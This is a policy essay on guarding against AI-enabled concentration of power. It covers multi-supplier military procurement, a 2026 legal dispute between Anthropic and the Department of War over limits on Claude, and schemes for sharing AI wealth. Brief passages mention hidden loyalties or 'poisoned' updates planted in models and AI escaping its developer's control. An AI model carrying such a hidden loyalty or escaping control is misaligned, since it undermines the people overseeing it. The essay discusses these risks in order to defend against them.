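A government can test AI systems before it gives them any of its powers. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the government should verify that the systems will obey the law even when told not to. A government can also buy systems for its army and other critical services from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems doesn't affect all of them.

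Buying military AI from several suppliers gives only limited protection against a coup. If an army buys its machines equally from five companies, each company's machines make up a fifth of the force, which may be enough for a coup. The number of suppliers also doesn't matter if all the machines obey one commander, so Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. An army could reserve this slower procedure for operations inside its own country, where it seldom has to respond to an attack within minutes.

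Legislatures, courts and auditors will struggle to supervise a government that has much better AI than they do. Forethought proposes sharing each AI ability as widely as its dangers allow.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Plan strategy | The public, or if that is too dangerous, company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hack computers | First the people who secure critical systems, while others monitor their use of it |
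| Do AI research | The developer's staff and its auditors |
| Design weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

A parliamentary committee with its own AI could check every contract the defence ministry signed for machines controlled by one person. This would only work if the ministry handed over the contracts and the developer of the committee's AI wasn't hiding anything itself.

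### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to two limits on its use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which could help someone take over a state.

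The limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If an official had ignored the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned about it only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The same gap in the law weakens the proposal for law-following AI, because a system that obeyed every law could still compile files on millions of people if no law forbade it.

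On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the government from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

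Amodei answered publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth said Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to fight in two courts.

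On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper hearing and misused the first statute. The department had claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and said the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The day after the formal designation, the official whose memo justified it had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

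In the other case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation. The order is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military procures AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would add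 more.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings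 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### What a refusal achieved

Anthropic refused the government and stayed in business, partly because a court suspended the first designation within weeks. Without the suspension, the company expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the department of AI. Having several suppliers protects a government against a disloyal company, but it also lets the government replace a company that refuses its demands.

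The September ruling could also discourage developers from building law-following AI for the armed forces. A model that refuses unlawful orders has built-in restrictions, and the Pentagon may disagree with the developer about which orders are lawful. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, wrote in dissent that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If the majority's reading survives, Congress could still write her reading into law by exempting any refusal that a supplier has disclosed in advance.

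The department's fear of a poisoned update had some basis, since a hidden loyalty could reach an army that way. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That is a reason to audit every supplier's models, including those of companies that never disagree with the government.

### What current rules cover

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules mostly concern particular uses of AI. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, a tool a repressive government might want. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that regulators who focus on uses give comparatively little attention to who holds power over the underlying technology.

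A 2025 California law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that involve mass-casualty weapons, crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight, or AI that escapes its developer's control. This definition might not cover a chief executive using obedient AI to take over a government without bloodshed.

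American military policy has moved away from such limits. Forethought considered contracts between developers and governments a particularly promising safeguard because they are fairly easy to introduce. But on 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed his department to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Under such a contract, a developer can still train its model to refuse illegal orders, but it can't forbid a legal use it considers dangerous. Most safeguards inside companies remain voluntary, so the strictest company takes on burdens that its rivals can avoid.

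### Whom to trust with the veto

Hegseth had a point when he objected to a company deciding what an army may do, since nobody elected Amodei. Forethought lists technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic could not enforce its terms this way. If it had been able to switch Claude off whenever Hegseth's department broke them, it could also have done so to get a better contract or to help somebody seize power.

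Giving the switch to the government would remove that danger but leave the president unchecked. Asking who can change what an army's AI will refuse to do makes the choice clearer.

| Who must agree to a change | Can a company abuse it alone? | Can a president abuse it alone? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | No | The army depends on a private company |
| The president | No | Yes | The machines obey whoever holds the office |
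| Both | No | No | They may be allies |
| Both, and a court or legislative committee | No | No | Changes are slow, and the president may have chosen the judges |

Requiring both an elected leader and an AI company to agree would not stop them from acting together, and nonplus considers such an alliance one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. Requiring a third approval, from a court or committee, is therefore worth some delay. It need not slow the army in battle, since it would apply to changes in the rules and not to individual orders. The court or committee would need its own experts to confirm that the system in use was the one it had approved.

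Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide power further, among people, the state, companies and AI systems themselves, which they treat as a separate actor in society. An AI system that always obeys its owner doesn't help balance power, because it only makes the owner stronger. A law-following system could help, since it would sometimes refuse its owner, but only if the owner couldn't retrain it.

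All these checks require people outside the company and the president's office who can still get others to follow their decisions. In 2026 a judge could suspend the government's measures because officials obeyed her, even while they appealed.

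## Ways to share the gains

Even if courts and parliaments restrain the owners of AI, people whose wages disappear will need another income. A government could tax the owners and distribute the money to everyone, give everyone a share of the ownership, or make sure everyone has their own AI to use.

Money and ownership can be worth the same to the people who receive them. Suppose one member of the ten-person economy owns all the machines, which do all the work and produce 300. A 20% tax on the owner raises 60, or 6 for each person, which is what each used to earn in wages. A public fund that owned 20% of the machines would also receive 60. But the government has to collect the tax every year, and the owner can try to avoid it each time.

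### Money

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without conditions. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments have generally found little effect on how much people work and some improvement in their well-being, but no country has adopted a basic income permanently. The experiments also provide little evidence about how to pay for one when wages, the usual tax base, are shrinking.

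A fixed payment soon becomes small compared with other incomes. If the economy grows by 18% a year, as it eventually does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, a fixed payment that starts at 20% of average income falls below 4% within ten years. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to income from capital. They expect the owners of capital to lobby against this, and the owners would only have to stop the payment from rising, not abolish it.

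Capital is hard to tax because its owners can move it abroad. Land and energy are easier to tax, since land can't move and meters already record how much electricity a data centre uses, but natural resources bring in less than 5% of all income. Governments could also charge for each token, the small piece of text that a language model processes. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and others for governments to limit the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before they built anything, so payment would be harder to avoid.

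### Which policies keep working

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies at three stages of automation. In the first, people use AI as a tool. In the second, AI does some essential tasks alone, while others still need people. In the third, AI can do every essential task. During the first two stages, human labor remains scarce, so inequality rises for a while and then returns to roughly its earlier level. In the third, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots.

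| Policy | While some essential tasks need people | Once AI can do them all |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for everyone | Makes both ownership and income more equal | The same |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | Makes income more equal, but not ownership | The same |
| Permits for robots and compute, paid out equally | Makes income more equal, but not ownership | The same |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out equally | Has a weaker effect on income | The same |
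| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Has a weaker effect on income | Weaker still if AI uses much of the output for other purposes |
| Tax on AI use, paid out equally | Helps at first, then fades | Helps at first, then fades |

The ranking hardly changes between stages, but the choice matters far more at the final stage, when wages no longer spread income widely. The token tax ranks last because Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become abundant and so earn little of the economy's income. That might not happen if one developer had an AI model that nobody could copy and kept charging a high price for it. Their economic model also gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so a government can't use it to work out what rate to set.

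### Ownership

Growiec and colleagues use the term universal basic capital for schemes that give everyone a right to part of the income from capital. The payments grow with the capital, so nobody has to vote for an increase. One proposal they describe would make large companies give some of their shares to a public fund in proportion to their sales in the country, so they would gain little by moving their headquarters abroad.

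People must not be able to sell these rights, or a few buyers could end up with most of them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid transition as an example of how sudden economic change can enrich a few oligarchs. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a safer design, in which citizens would invest coupons in competing mutual funds but could not sell the coupons for cash.

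American output is now about $30 trillion a year. If it tripled to $90 trillion and 90% went to capital, a fund that owned a tenth of that capital would receive $8.1 trillion a year. The fund could pay each of the roughly 340 million US residents about $24,000 a year, or everyone in the world about $1,000.

The $24,000 would not quite make up for the lost wages. If the labour share is 60% today, wages are about $53,000 per resident. In the larger economy they would fall to about $26,000, and the dividend would bring the total to about $50,000. The average person with no other capital would be slightly poorer, even though the economy would be three times the size. For that person to break even, the fund would have to own a ninth of the capital.

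The fund couldn't safely pay out all its income, either. If other owners reinvested half of theirs and the fund reinvested none, its share of the capital would shrink. To keep its one-tenth share, the fund would have to reinvest half as well, which would reduce the dividend to $12,000.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both put oil money into public funds. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that Alaska's fund pays each citizen $1,000 to $2,000 a year, and that Norway's is now worth $2.3 trillion, or about $410,000 per Norwegian. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, currently about $12,000 per person, through the ordinary budget rather than sending citizens cheques.

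Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the yearly payment. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the payment, cutting it from about $2,000 to about $1,000, even though Alaskans still had their fund and their votes. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he had the power to do so.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds with money from oil that belonged to the state, whereas a government that wants shares in AI companies has to buy them, take them as a tax or persuade the companies to give them away. The United States also runs a budget deficit, so it has no surplus to invest as Norway did. This is a good objection to buying the shares with public money, but not to taking them as a tax.

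### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI as saying the fund would cover every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets". By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

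Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes his bill. It would require leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue to hand over half their stock as a one-time tax. Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, a little over $1,000 per American. That is less than a twentieth of the $24,000 in the example above, because today's AI companies earn far less than the owners of an automated economy would.

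Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. That supports some payment, but it doesn't justify giving the public half of AI companies' stock, or giving it only to Americans. Still, Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that most Americans think the companies should hand over half.

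In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. At a $1 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth about $150 per US resident, and a 5% annual payout would give each resident about $7 a year. OpenAI might gain more from the arrangement than the public would. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

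In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines as well as share the wealth from them.

The US government already owns shares in many companies, but the public receives no dividend from them. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration acquired its stakes without approval from Congress. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has "a personal stake in the teams". In November President Trump said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia too, but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

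The largest holding shows how risky such a portfolio can be. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. The government still has a large profit, but people who relied on a dividend to pay rent would struggle with a fall of a third.

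Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government shareholdings overlook their civic benefits. These benefits depend on who votes the government's shares. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission could use the fund's shares to block companies' decisions. The president would nominate all seven members, and the Senate would confirm them. A president with a loyal Senate could therefore gain influence over every leading AI company.

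The fund could give up its votes, but then the companies' founders would keep control. Roemer's competing mutual funds would avoid both problems, since no single commission would vote for everyone. They would also send the income to citizens instead of the treasury. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to harm democracy when governments started to receive the profits that had gone to foreign companies. It may therefore be safer if rulers never handle the money.

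### The Windfall Clause

An AI developer could also commit now to sharing its future profits. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed in 2020, is a binding commitment to give away part of the developer's profits if they ever become extremely large. The share rises as those profits grow relative to world economic output.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion. A developer might promise to share none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10% of output. If it made a profit of $100 billion, it would owe nothing. If it made $5 trillion, it would owe about $809 billion, or about $100 for each person in the world.

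A developer that thought it had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion would give up only about $8 billion on average by signing the clause, and would gain goodwill from its staff and from governments. It would have much less reason to sign once the $5 trillion looked likely. The clause also suits people outside the United States, because a company can promise money to the whole world without asking American voters.

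No leading developer has publicly adopted the clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. In April 2025 Drago and Laine noted that OpenAI was changing its structure to remove such limits. OpenAI completed the change that October, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead.

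Whether the new arrangement is worse for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old limits would have let investors keep $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules but would now receive about $250 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion but would now receive $2.5 trillion. The nonprofit therefore loses most when profits are extremely large, which is the situation the Windfall Clause was meant for.

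OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' profits after six years, before there was any windfall to share. Outsiders had some influence, since OpenAI decided to leave its nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A promise to limit profits is safer if someone outside the company has the legal right to enforce it.

### AI for everyone

Drago and Laine would rather keep people productive than support them after they lose their jobs. They want developers to build tools that people direct, instead of agents that replace them. A small business could train a model on its own knowledge, and people could keep control of their data and sell access to it. Later, everyone might have an AI agent that earned money for them, and the state would tax the person, not the agent. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, so that a human always owned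 the proceeds.

If a system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, an employer can afford to replace a worker with it, but the worker may not be able to afford one to compete. Drago and Laine therefore favour open models and cheap hardware, and hope that every home will eventually have its own AI chip. They accept that renting AI is cheaper for now, because a data centre can serve many customers at once. Encryption and other safeguards could keep the data centre's operator from seeing what customers do.

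Restrepo suggests that societies could treat compute as a public or semi-public resource, much like land, and share the returns. Guaranteed compute would be a form of ownership if people could either use their share or rent it out. But there isn't enough compute yet to replace many wages. By Restrepo's estimates, if governments divided all the world's computers equally, each person would get at most about one 80,000th of the computing power of a human brain. Today's models are useful with much less than a whole brain's computing power, but a share this small would earn very little rent.

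Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which people work alongside AI, so that more of them can acquire skills, savings and businesses before it ends. They concede that working with AI may help the most talented people most, which would make incomes less equal. Their plan is a plausible way to gain time, but people who save nothing during those years would still need money or shares afterwards.

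### What would be hardest to take away

Each of these transfers lasts only while the people who receive it can defend it. Strikes would give them little protection once machines did most of the work, so they would have to rely on elections, courts and allies among the owners.

| What people have | How someone could take it away | When to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| A basic income | Pass an ordinary law, or let the economy outgrow the payment | While voters can still make the owners of AI pay taxes |
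| A public fund | Pass a law that redirects its income, or move company profits out of its reach | Before AI shares become much more valuable |
| Shares in their own names | Expropriate millions of people, or dilute their shares | Before AI shares become much more valuable |
| A constitutional right to a share of capital income | Amend the constitution, or ignore the courts | Before AI replaces the officials who carry out court rulings |
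| AI on their own hardware | Confiscate the hardware, or wait for it to become obsolete | Now, with regular replacements |

Ownership is probably harder to revoke than an income because other shareholders have an interest in defending it. A law that confiscated a cleaner's AI shares would alarm everyone else who owned some, including people who could afford good lawyers. The cleaner would lose these allies if she held a class of share that only ordinary citizens have, so her shares should carry the same legal rights as everyone else's, except the right to sell.

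Even ordinary shares don't protect people from a controlling owner who moves the profits elsewhere. Suppose citizens own half of a developer, and its founder sets up a second company that buys the developer's best model cheaply and sells access to it. The citizens still own half of the developer, but it no longer earns much. Sanders's bill would require companies to separate their AI business from everything else, which would give them a strong incentive to leave as much as possible in the part that stays private.

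A constitutional guarantee could apply to all income from capital, wherever owners moved their capital. In most countries, repealing it would also take more than one ordinary vote. But a guarantee of a fixed sum would shrink relative to the economy as the economy grew, and a guarantee of a percentage would still depend on judges and tax officials who could establish what owners earned. A guarantee would work best if people also held shares, because a government would then have to overcome both protections.

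Waiting makes a stake in AI companies more expensive. If the leading companies' stock is worth $14 trillion, a tenth of it costs $1.4 trillion. After a tenfold rise in share prices, that tenth would cost $14 trillion, and shareholders would have much more money to spend on resisting a tax. A basic income can wait longer, because paying every American $24,000 a year would take about 27% of output today but only 9% after output had tripled. But the longer a government waits, the fewer voters may still have jobs, and the more its budget may depend on the companies it needs to tax.

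People in other countries would have the hardest time defending any of these transfers, because they can't vote in American elections. A worldwide dividend of $1,000 would nearly double the income of someone who lives on $3 a day, but American voters could raise their own payment about 24-fold by keeping the money at home. Foreign governments can already buy shares in listed AI companies, as Norway's fund does. But the shares would still be subject to American law, and they could be frozen, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. A country that relied on AI dividends would therefore have to stay on good terms with the country where the companies were based.
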